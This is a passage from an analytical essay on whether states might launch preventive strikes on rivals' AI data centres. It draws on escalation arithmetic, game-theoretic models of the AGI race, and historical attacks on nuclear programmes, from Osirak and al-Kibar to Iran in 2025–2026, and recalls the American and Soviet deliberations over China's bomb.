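Suppose Chinese leaders begin with these beliefs about the United States: a 90 per cent chance that it would never attack without provocation, a 9 per cent chance that it would bomb only AI sites, and a 1 per cent chance that it wants to destroy China's nuclear forces. After a US strike on Chinese data centres, they can rule out the first possibility. If they think the other two kinds of government are equally likely to begin with data centres, they should raise the chance of a disarming attack from 1 to 10 per cent. If they think a government bent on disarming China would be only a fifth as likely to begin there, because it would give up the advantage of surprise,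 the chance rises to just over 2 per cent.

Both figures are far below 4/7, but leaders do not know how nervous their opponents are. Schelling described the worry that fear might grow as each side thinks about what the other expects it to do. Suppose that after the strike, when China has dispersed its missiles, each government sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack whatever happens. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that the other side's leaders would attack if they put the risk of being attacked above 5 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that they would attack if they put it above 25 per cent.

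The most nervous leaders would attack when the danger is 10 per cent, which raises the overall danger to 30 per cent. The next group then attacks, raising the danger to 60 per cent. Now even a government with the payoffs in the table should attack. If the process had begun at 2 per cent, it would have stopped there, because no leader would attack at that level.

The attacker therefore has a strong reason to make the strike look different from the start of a disarming attack. The spiral also depends on the assumption that leaders work through several rounds of each other's reasoning and must choose at once. War games offer some evidence about how people actually behave.

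### From data centres to nuclear use

A strike could also lead to nuclear use more slowly, by starting a conventional war. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the target retaliates, a 0.3 chance that retaliation leads to general war, and a 0.1 chance that a general war leads to nuclear use. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.024. If there is also a 0.002 chance that the target mistakes the first missiles for a nuclear attack and uses nuclear weapons immediately, the total chance of nuclear use is about 0.026, or a little over one in forty.

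On these figures, the chance of general war is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. This is above the break-even point of 0.2 in the strike example, so the government in that example should not attack, even if it ignores the nuclear danger.

Now suppose that the two states are already fighting a general war, with the same 0.1 chance of nuclear use, and that bombing data centres would raise it to 0.11. The strike adds 0.01, compared with 0.026 from peace, because it can no longer start the war. The total risk is still about four times as high in wartime. A government could therefore be right that peace is safer and still add more risk by striking then. The comparison would reverse if the wartime strike added more than 0.026, for instance because the data centres also served nuclear command and control.

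People who doubt that a conventional war would become nuclear have more reason to worry about an immediate misreading of the first missiles than about the slower route. If the last probability in the chain is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the slower route contributes 0.00024, while the immediate misreading contributes 0.002, about eight times as much. Evidence that governments can keep a war conventional would not lower the estimated probability of that misreading.

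No model can supply the true values. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A model may still show that strikes make war more likely, even if nobody could predict whether a particular strike would cause one.

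### Models of the race to AGI

Two RAND researchers have applied the theory of preventive war to AI in some detail. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify four variables that shape the pressure to attack:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
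- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

In the strike example, the shift in power is the loss of 40, and effectiveness is the 0.5 chance of averting it. The main drawback of striking is the risk of war. Peace is less valuable to a leader who believes conflict with the rival is inevitable, because that leader may think a strike only changes when the conflict happens.

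Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect it to help in a war, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, puts the odds of attack highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop it. Clark (2025) pointed out in issue 430 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, that experts who persuade policymakers that AGI will be immensely powerful may also make them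 more willing to attack a rival.

The LessWrong post also starts from Fearon's theory but concludes that there is a significant risk of what it calls pre-emptive war. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range of opinion and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. The theory cannot be used to decide between these views, because it only implies that a large enough shift in power can make war attractive. The two sides disagree about how large a shift AGI would cause and what preventing that shift would cost.

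Fearon expects AGI to leave the nuclear balance largely intact. In his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume, he argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying nearly all of its enemy's weapons or by building a nearly perfect defence. Destroying the weapons would require a vast number of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could test. A thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, would all succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. The enemy could also add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's country.

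This would remove much of the reason for a preventive strike. North Korea has only 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon therefore thinks that a state with AGI would gain much less power over a nuclear rival than many people fear, and that the prospect does not warrant a preemptive attack. He compares serious conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that is losing on the battlefield can still win if it cares more about the outcome, as China might well do after an American strike on its territory.

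His conclusion depends on limits to what AGI can do. He writes that if people may imagine any capability the laws of physics allow, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. He accepts that AI could make a disarming attack somewhat more likely to succeed, but he still considers a premeditated attack unlikely and is more concerned about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis.

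Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it feared that AGI would soon let its rival disarm it, even if this was technically impossible. Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, some governments may not be convinced in time.

Other models address why states race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

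When (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. When *c* is larger, they have a coordination problem, and both going slowly is also stable. The table shows one country's expected payoffs for *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, which put the dividing line at *c* = 20.

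| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country alone accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Only the other country accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue until AGI arrives, with ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. In one version, each country sticks to the pace it chose at the start. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable if a country gets at least 1.1 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 10. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer.

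Neither country can attack in this model. War appears only as part of the shared cost, which can include instability between great powers. Both governments also have the same information and see the benefits and risks the same way, so neither can misjudge the other as the attacker does in the strike example. The report suggests differing perceptions and private information as possible extensions.

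*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include attacks. It begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. The players thus carry out the sabotage that MAIM's supporters hope states will only need to threaten.

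Root then adds powerful new weapons from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each makes the competition more intense and less stable. The result for strikes fits Schelling's reasoning, because the option of striking first gives each side another reason to fear waiting. The result for repeated play differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that repetition can support restraint when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and going slowly brings large benefits in the meantime. The effect of repetition therefore depends in large part on what the players can do to each other between rounds.

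Root's last extension includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI systems and the spread of dangerous technology. These could give Washington and Beijing a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when the shared cost is high, but they stress that each government would need a way to verify that the other was holding back. In the table's example with a shared cost of 30, a government would do better to accelerate if it thought the chance of its rival accelerating was above one third.

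## Strikes on nuclear programmes in peace and in war

Several governments have bombed nuclear reactors and related plants because they feared what a rival might do with a nuclear bomb in a few years. No state at peace has bombed a rival's data centres to slow its AI programme, so those attacks are the closest historical evidence of when a government strikes first and how the target responds.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

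*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. A case counted as an attack if a government used force against such facilities to delay the development of a bomb. It counted as serious consideration if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack that never took place, asked another government to help with one, or argued for one in private deliberations. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a nuclear plant in South Africa, but Washington did not agree.

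They found three factors that made states more likely to attack or think seriously about it:

- The two states had already fought each other.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two states had divergent foreign policy interests.

In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model, the coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), which does not mean that an attack was 2.8 times as likely. If earlier conflict made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance about five times in a thousand. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same numbers. This confirms the calculation but not the way Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

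Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes, and that concern about international condemnation did not seem to matter either. They concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. If the same is true of AI, a government that expected lasting defeat from a rival's AGI might attack even if it thought the rival would retaliate.

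But Fuhrmann gives contrary examples in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The United States refrained from bombing nuclear facilities in China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military costs were too high. India called off a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, partly because officials feared that other countries would condemn it.

These findings are easier to reconcile if fear of the consequences affects the final decision more than the earlier deliberations. A government may consider a strike despite the risk of retaliation, then cancel it because of that risk. The period also had few attacks, so a statistical study could easily miss a moderate deterrent effect.

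### Why most of the attacks came during wars

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. The data for the 2010 study end in 2000, so they include only the first. We can therefore learn a good deal from that study about what makes a state feel threatened, but very little about what happens when a state starts hostilities.

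The count of two peacetime strikes depends on when one considers peace to have begun. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Baghdad for obstructing inspections, and in December 1998 American and British forces hit a plant linked to Iraq's nuclear programme. The Gulf War had ended in 1991, but the United States was still using force to make Iraq comply with the postwar terms, and Fuhrmann and Kreps evidently did not regard this as peace.

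The other attacks took place during open wars. In 1942, British commandos failed to destroy a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. Allied bombers hit it in November 1943 and delayed production by a few months. In 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry that Germany was using to move the heavy water out of Norway. Iraq repeatedly bombed a nuclear power plant that Iran was building at Bushehr in the 1980s, and American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991.

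Iran's behaviour towards Iraq shows how war can make a state more willing to strike a nuclear programme. In 1977 Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear facilities, but Iran was not interested. In September 1980 Iraq invaded Iran, and within days Iranian aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on their way home from another raid, causing minor damage. The target was much the same, but Iran no longer risked starting a war by attacking it. The comparison is imperfect because the 1979 revolution had also replaced Iran's government.

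Fuhrmann and Kreps explain the pattern differently. They think earlier fighting makes a state fear that its enemy would use a nuclear bomb to settle the disputes behind that fighting. Without such a history, states rarely feel threatened enough to accept the risks of attacking. Both explanations are plausible, and both apply to a state already at war.

Wartime attacks reveal little about how a victim would respond to an opening strike. Iran and Iraq were already bombing each other, so we cannot separate Iran's response to the raids on Bushehr from the rest of its war effort. The attacker's purpose can also be hard to isolate. Iraq, for example, bombed Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy.

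Wartime attacks also tended to delay nuclear programmes less than peacetime strikes did. In 1991 many American bombs missed their targets, and some Iraqi facilities survived because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. In 1981 and 2007 Israel had a single main facility to destroy and could choose when to attack, but even those strikes caused only modest delays.

### Four attacks compared

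Four attacks since 1980 on states with nuclear programmes most closely resemble an opening strike. They differ in how peaceful the situation was beforehand and in how much the attackers tried to destroy.

| Attack | Were the states at peace? | What did the attackers hit? | How did the victim respond? | Why did it stop there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Not fighting, after several earlier wars | One reactor | Diplomatic protest and a secret nuclear programme | Iraq was already at war with Iran |
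| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Not fighting, after several earlier wars | One unfinished reactor | Denial; it bulldozed the site | Syria was weaker, and secrecy reduced the pressure to retaliate |
| Israel, then the United States, on Iran, 2025 | No continuous fighting, but Iran and Israel had exchanged strikes in 2024 | Nuclear sites; Israel also hit commanders, scientists, air defences and missiles | Missiles and drones against Israel; one salvo at a US base in Qatar | A ceasefire after twelve days |
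| The United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | A ceasefire since June 2025 | Armed forces and senior leaders | Attacks on US bases and civilian infrastructure across the region | It did not; the war went on for weeks |

### Osirak, 1981

France had supplied the Osirak reactor to Iraq for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it. But Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed Saddam Hussein would use it to make bombs and destroy Israel. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

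Iraq did not retaliate militarily but went to the UN Security Council, which condemned the attack. Libya hoped to bomb Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona in return and sought help from Iraq and the Soviet Union, but Fuhrmann reports that neither showed much interest. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, and none came close, but by then it was in another war.

The most obvious reason for Iraq's restraint is that it had been fighting Iran for almost nine months. It also had no border with Israel, so it could not easily have sent ground forces. Neither circumstance had anything to do with how carefully Israel had limited its attack. A government that was not already at war might have responded quite differently to the same raid.

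The loss of the reactor had mixed effects on Iraq's nuclear programme. France refused to help further, making it harder for Iraq to continue openly. But Iraqi leaders put more effort into a secret weapons programme, which may have come close to success before the 1991 war interrupted it. This fits the earlier argument that a target is likely to rebuild and that the attacker may want to strike again. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1990s, though the 1991 war began over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

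### How secrecy helped Syria to absorb its loss

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build at al-Kibar. Bush thought the raid would be militarily easy but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. Israel attacked alone in September, before the reactor had begun operating.

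Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018. The Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, said that Israeli aircraft had hit an unused military building, and Syria bulldozed what remained, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more.

Both governments benefited from keeping quiet. If Assad had accused Israel of destroying a reactor, he would have had to explain why he was secretly building one. If Israel had boasted, it would have humiliated him in front of his own officers and made it harder for him to do nothing. As long as neither gave a full account, Assad could present the raid as a minor violation of Syrian airspace. Few foreign leaders condemned Israel, so Syria was also under little outside pressure to respond.

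It's hard to say how much of Syria's restraint was due to this secrecy. Syria still did not retaliate after American officials publicly described the building as a reactor in April 2008, but seven months had passed by then and the pressure to retaliate may have faded. Syria was also much weaker than Israel and might have done nothing even if Israel had announced the raid the next morning.

A government that bombed data centres could not expect the same cooperation from the victim. Owning a large data centre breaks no international agreement, so the victim would have nothing to hide and could gain sympathy by publicising the attack. Customers would also notice their services failing. A cyberattack on a training run would be easier to deny, especially if the victim wanted to conceal how advanced its system was or how easily someone had broken in.

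### Iran's replies in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage suggested. A major reason for caution, according to their research, was that Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over several sites, might have other undiscovered ones, and had the experts to rebuild fairly quickly.

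By 2025 the first reason no longer held, because Iran and Israel had attacked each other's territory directly in April and October 2024. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The attack is therefore consistent with the finding about earlier violence, even though Fuhrmann and Kreps had considered this case unlikely.

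Israel's campaign against Iran was also much broader than its raids on Iraq and Syria. Iran had many more sites, so the Israeli air force had to suppress Iran's air defences to return safely for repeated strikes. It also attacked the missiles that Iran could use to retaliate. The plan to damage Iran's nuclear programme thus included attacks on its conventional forces from the first day, as a plan to strike several defended data centres might.

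Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles and drones at Israel. On 22 June the United States joined the war and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, dropping fourteen very large bombs designed to destroy underground facilities. Iran's reply to the United States the next day was much more restrained. It warned that an attack was coming, then fired fourteen missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and killed nobody. Iranian officials pointed out that the number of missiles matched the number of bombs. Iran and Israel began a ceasefire on 24 June.

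Iran's choice of fourteen missiles illustrates the symmetry that Schelling thought could help opponents find a limit. Washington could recognise the salvo as an answer to its own attack, and the lack of casualties made it easier to treat the matter as closed. But Iran's leaders had other reasons to stop. They were losing heavily to Israel and had little to gain from a longer war with the United States. The American strike also came during an existing war, as Israel, an American ally, had been fighting Iran for more than a week.

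In the second attack, in February 2026, the United States and Israel struck Iran's military and senior leaders, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, a June 2026 article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College. Iran responded with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026) reports that Iran also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export much of their oil. Fuhrmann had suggested years earlier that Iran might close the strait in retaliation for a strike on its nuclear facilities, but Iran had left it open in 2025.

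One possible explanation is that the attackers' aims looked different. Iran could treat the American strike in June 2025 as limited to three sites. An attack on the country's leaders would have been much harder to treat as limited, and leaders who think an enemy wants to remove them have less reason to hold anything in reserve. But Israel had also killed senior commanders in 2025, so the contrast is stronger for the United States than for Israel.

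Another explanation is that Iran's restraint in 2025 had not protected it. Iranian leaders had made a measured reply to the United States and accepted a ceasefire, but eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again. Iranian leaders may have concluded that another measured reply would only invite a third attack. Chinese leaders might have the same fear of repeated strikes after a raid on their data centres. The target, the scale of the attack and Iran's experience all changed between the two cases, so we can't tell which mattered most.

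In both cases the attackers presumably expected to benefit from Iran's weakness. They were largely right that Iran's reply in 2025 would be limited. If they used that reply to predict the next one, they would have underestimated how far Iran was willing to spread the war. A government that bombed a rival's data centres once without serious consequences could likewise underestimate the rival's response to a second strike.

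### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents cloud computing to other organisations. A third data centre was hit in Bahrain. An article published by Georgia Tech describes the attacks as the first in which a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres during a war.

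Banks, payment platforms and other organisations in the region also lost digital services because of the damage to Amazon's sites. Vogt and Kollars count all three sites as AWS data centres that Iran struck, while the Georgia Tech article says it is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

Iran then declared that eighteen large technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, were legitimate military targets. Vogt and Kollars think the attacks let Iran punish American companies and the Gulf organisations that relied on them, and threaten further damage if its demands were not met. Iran did not give this explanation itself.

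Murphy (2026), in *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war*, is more cautious about the first attacks. Defenders intercepted the vast majority of the weapons fired at the Emirates, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. Commercial data centres are large, fairly fragile and have no air defences of their own, so Murphy suggests that Iran may have hit the two in the Emirates because they were easy to hit. The later attack on Oracle and the list of eighteen companies make a deliberate campaign more likely, but Iran may have adopted that policy only after seeing how much attention the first attacks received.

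Whether the data centres were lawful targets depends largely on what they were used for. The law scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos, quoted in The Intercept (2026), says an attacker may target a data centre used solely or primarily for military purposes. He includes centres that support the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, through which the Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A company's contract with the Pentagon does not show that a particular building in Dubai or Bahrain is used for military work. Iran's list named whole companies, so it was much broader than Kalpouzos's test would allow.

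Analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) say that both the United States and Iran hit data centres in the Gulf during the war. The US military was using AI in combat operations against Iran, so each side had a military reason to damage the other's computing.

The attacks show that cheap drones that get past air defences can put a large data centre out of action and disrupt organisations that have no part in the war. But the AWS sites served many ordinary customers, and Iran was not trying to stop the development of a powerful AI system. A strike on a site used only to train AI might disrupt fewer businesses but seem much more threatening to the government that depended on it.

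Iran's attacks on American-owned data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain are a poor guide to how a state would respond to an opening strike, because they took place during a war. They also hit buildings in third countries rather than on American soil. Many other missiles and drones were hitting the Emirates and Bahrain at the same time, so we could not attribute a particular response to the loss of the data centres even if we knew every decision the two governments made that week.

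Commercial reactions are easier to observe. Vogt and Kollars report that security worries have not fully deterred investors, who are still funding very large data centres in Saudi Arabia and Oman. US defence planners now have to consider how to protect computing that armed forces use abroad.

The location of the buildings may matter as much as their function. Vogt and Kollars note that most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. An attacker may find it less risky to hit a rival's data centres in a smaller country, as Iran did. Hu Xijin would have China begin its retaliation with such targets. But Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, although American firms are investing heavily in data centres there. Attacking a rival's data centre in another country can bring that country into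 the war.

### The weakness of the targets

Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have nuclear weapons when they were attacked. All of the attackers did, although Israel has never officially confirmed its arsenal. We can therefore infer little from the victims' restraint about how a nuclear-armed state would respond. None of the victims could have mistaken a conventional raid for an attack on its nuclear arsenal, moved its warheads or felt pressure to use them before losing them. The cases can help us judge how often a strike leads to a wider war, but not how often that war would become nuclear.

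There is some evidence that having nuclear weapons discourages attack. In *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012), David Sobek, Dennis Foster and Samuel Robison found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to nuclear weapons and falls dramatically once it has them. The rise is what we would expect if attackers wanted to stop the state before it got the weapons. But AI may not follow the same pattern, because nobody agrees on what would count as having AGI, and a state such as China already has nuclear weapons that might discourage an attack.

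Attackers are also more likely to strike when they expect the victim to respond weakly, so the attacks in the record were probably safer than the ones governments decided against. Suppose ten nuclear programmes belong to weak states, where an attack has a 5 per cent chance of starting a major war, and ten belong to strong states, where the chance is 50 per cent. If governments attacked all twenty, we would expect war in 27.5 per cent of cases. If they attacked only the weak states, we would see war in about 5 per cent of cases and might conclude that attacks on nuclear programmes were usually safe.

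There is also a bias that partly runs the other way, because governments that decide to strike are often those that have underestimated the danger, as the earlier worked example showed. An attacker may therefore choose a target that is safer than average but still more dangerous than the attacker believes. We don't know the size of either bias, and there have been too few peacetime attacks to correct for them.

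Cancelled attacks are useful for this reason, even though nobody can observe what would have followed them. Fuhrmann thinks that if India had gone ahead with its raid in the 1980s, war with Pakistan would have been possible and perhaps likely. The list of such cases is probably incomplete, since researchers depend on memoirs, interviews and open archives, and secretive governments may have considered attacks we don't know about.

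By the measures in the 2010 study, China would be a country the United States might consider attacking, because the two fought in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their foreign policy interests often conflict. But Fuhrmann and Kreps derived those measures from attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, and the Korean fighting ended in 1953. Unlike Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, China also has AI computing spread over many sites and could retaliate with missiles.

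## When the target had nuclear weapons or was about to

In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. In 1969, when China already had a few nuclear missiles, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack the same programme. Neither country attacked. India did bomb Pakistan in 2019 and again in 2025, although both countries have nuclear weapons. These cases resemble a strike between nuclear powers more closely than the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria do.

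### American plans against China

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate over the Chinese nuclear programme. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would upset world politics intolerably. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and he expected nuclear weapons to make China more restrained.

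The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already reported in April on ways to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. They called overt military force unrealistic, because China might sign under pressure and then break the treaty. They also thought retaliation and escalation were likely if the United States acted alone, but that China might give in quickly if Moscow cooperated. China had no nuclear weapons yet, but it was still formally allied with the Soviet Union, which did.

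The Pentagon nevertheless asked the chiefs to plan a conventional air attack on the nuclear sites. The plan they finished in December needed a large number of flights, and doubts about whether conventional bombing would work probably explain why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites, a far more escalatory option. The CIA, meanwhile, discussed dropping commandos from Taiwan. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach sites so far inland, or whether China would shoot down their aircraft.

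Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, completed a study of the options in April 1964. He thought that destroying the sites would give India and perhaps Japan less reason to build nuclear weapons of their own. But he had several objections:

- The United States might not have found all the targets.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences.
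- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- Many governments would condemn an unprovoked attack.

Johnson also considered an attack during a limited war, for instance if China openly intervened in Laos or Vietnam. He thought other countries would accept this more easily. But he also saw that American bombers would have to fly deep into China, and that Beijing or Moscow could easily mistake the raid for the start of a major attack on the mainland.

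He was right to worry about the targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce it. The bomb used enriched uranium instead. Johnson thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was incomplete and might never be finished, but it had begun producing suitable uranium in January 1964. A successful raid on Baotou that summer would have left this uranium untouched.

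Johnson's case against a strike also depended on his 1963 argument that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, and that China wanted it mainly to deter attacks. If he was right, a strike would achieve too little to justify even a modest risk of war. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that Johnson had underestimated what a few Chinese weapons could do to American cities. They disagreed about how much harm a strike would prevent, as people now disagree about how much harm stopping a rival's AGI would prevent.

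The decision came on 15 September 1964, when four senior officials met for lunch. CIA director McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) lists the other three as Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy. All four were on the distribution list for Johnson's paper, the State Department's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), though they may not have read it.

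They decided that letting China test a bomb was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking China's nuclear sites only if hostilities had already begun, though they wanted to ask Moscow about joint action. President Lyndon Johnson approved this the same day. In November McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam.

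Escalation seems to have mattered more to the president than to the staff who wrote the studies. Robert Johnson repeatedly expressed doubts in his work about the targets and about how long a strike would delay China's program, while Burr and Richelson think the president was influenced most by his aversion to a confrontation with China. But he also faced an election in seven weeks, and the Soviet ambassador soon rebuffed another American approach. The documents do not show which consideration would have been enough by itself. China tested its bomb on 16 October, and the aggression that Kennedy had feared did not follow.

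### The Chinese alert of 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Gerson (2010) writes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao Zedong meant to deter Soviet pressure with one limited attack. Soviet leaders took it as a sign of growing Chinese aggression, and the two sides fought a larger battle on the island on 15 March. This was inadvertent escalation in RAND's sense, because Mao had misjudged how the Soviets would see the attack.

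The Soviet Union then offered talks while threatening nuclear attack. Radio broadcasts in Mandarin described the power of Soviet rockets, but Soviet officials denied making any threat. Chinese leaders thought the threats were mostly bluff until August, when Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments the same question.

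American analysts doubted that the Soviets would attack. The State Department put the chances at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Its analysts reasoned that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China could rebuild, and that an attack might lead to a long and possibly all-out war. The CIA considered a conventional air strike the most attractive of Moscow's military options but saw similar problems with it.

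The Soviets seem to have feared China's army more than its nuclear weapons. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, and most Soviet military specialists thought these would not survive a first strike. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who later defected, recalled that the Politburo was terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. He also recalled that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko favoured a massive nuclear attack, and that Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, warned that even a limited nuclear attack would start an unrelenting war.

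Memoirs like Shevchenko's are weaker evidence than the American documents from 1964. Gerson found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, though they may have considered a conventional one more seriously. He thinks they made the threats to force China into talks. Moscow may never have intended to attack, so we cannot say that the prospect of a long war stopped it from doing so.

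China agreed to talks, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September. Zhou told him that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. His warning carried far more authority than Hu Xijin's 2026 article about data centres, because Zhou was speaking for the government. But he was trying to deter an attack, so he had a strong reason to sound certain.

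Kosygin told Zhou that his government had no interest in a war. But when Chinese leaders studied the minutes, they noticed he had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior officials had met his plane when he returned home, and concluded that he might not have been speaking for his government. Mao and Defence Minister Lin Biao decided that the visit had been cover for a surprise attack, like Japan's diplomacy before Pearl Harbor.

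China's leaders had already feared that Kosygin's plane would bring commandos to Beijing. They then expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day, and the armed forces dispersed aircraft and put obstacles on runways. When nothing happened, they took this as a sign that the attack was still to come. They came to expect it around 20 October, when a Soviet delegation was due to arrive for negotiations. Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou.

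On 18 October Lin ordered the armed forces to disperse their tanks, aircraft and artillery, and told the missile force to prepare for launch. According to Gerson, this is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. Lin acted without Mao's prior approval, although he insisted that Mao would have to approve any launch. The order included a type of missile that was not yet operational. The Soviet delegation landed without incident, and talks began on 20 October.

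This supports the earlier argument that fear of the next attack can put nuclear forces on alert before anyone has damaged them. After an actual attack on Chinese soil, Chinese leaders would have more reason for that fear. The alert was secret, so it could not have deterred Moscow, though it might have alarmed Soviet leaders if their intelligence services had detected it.

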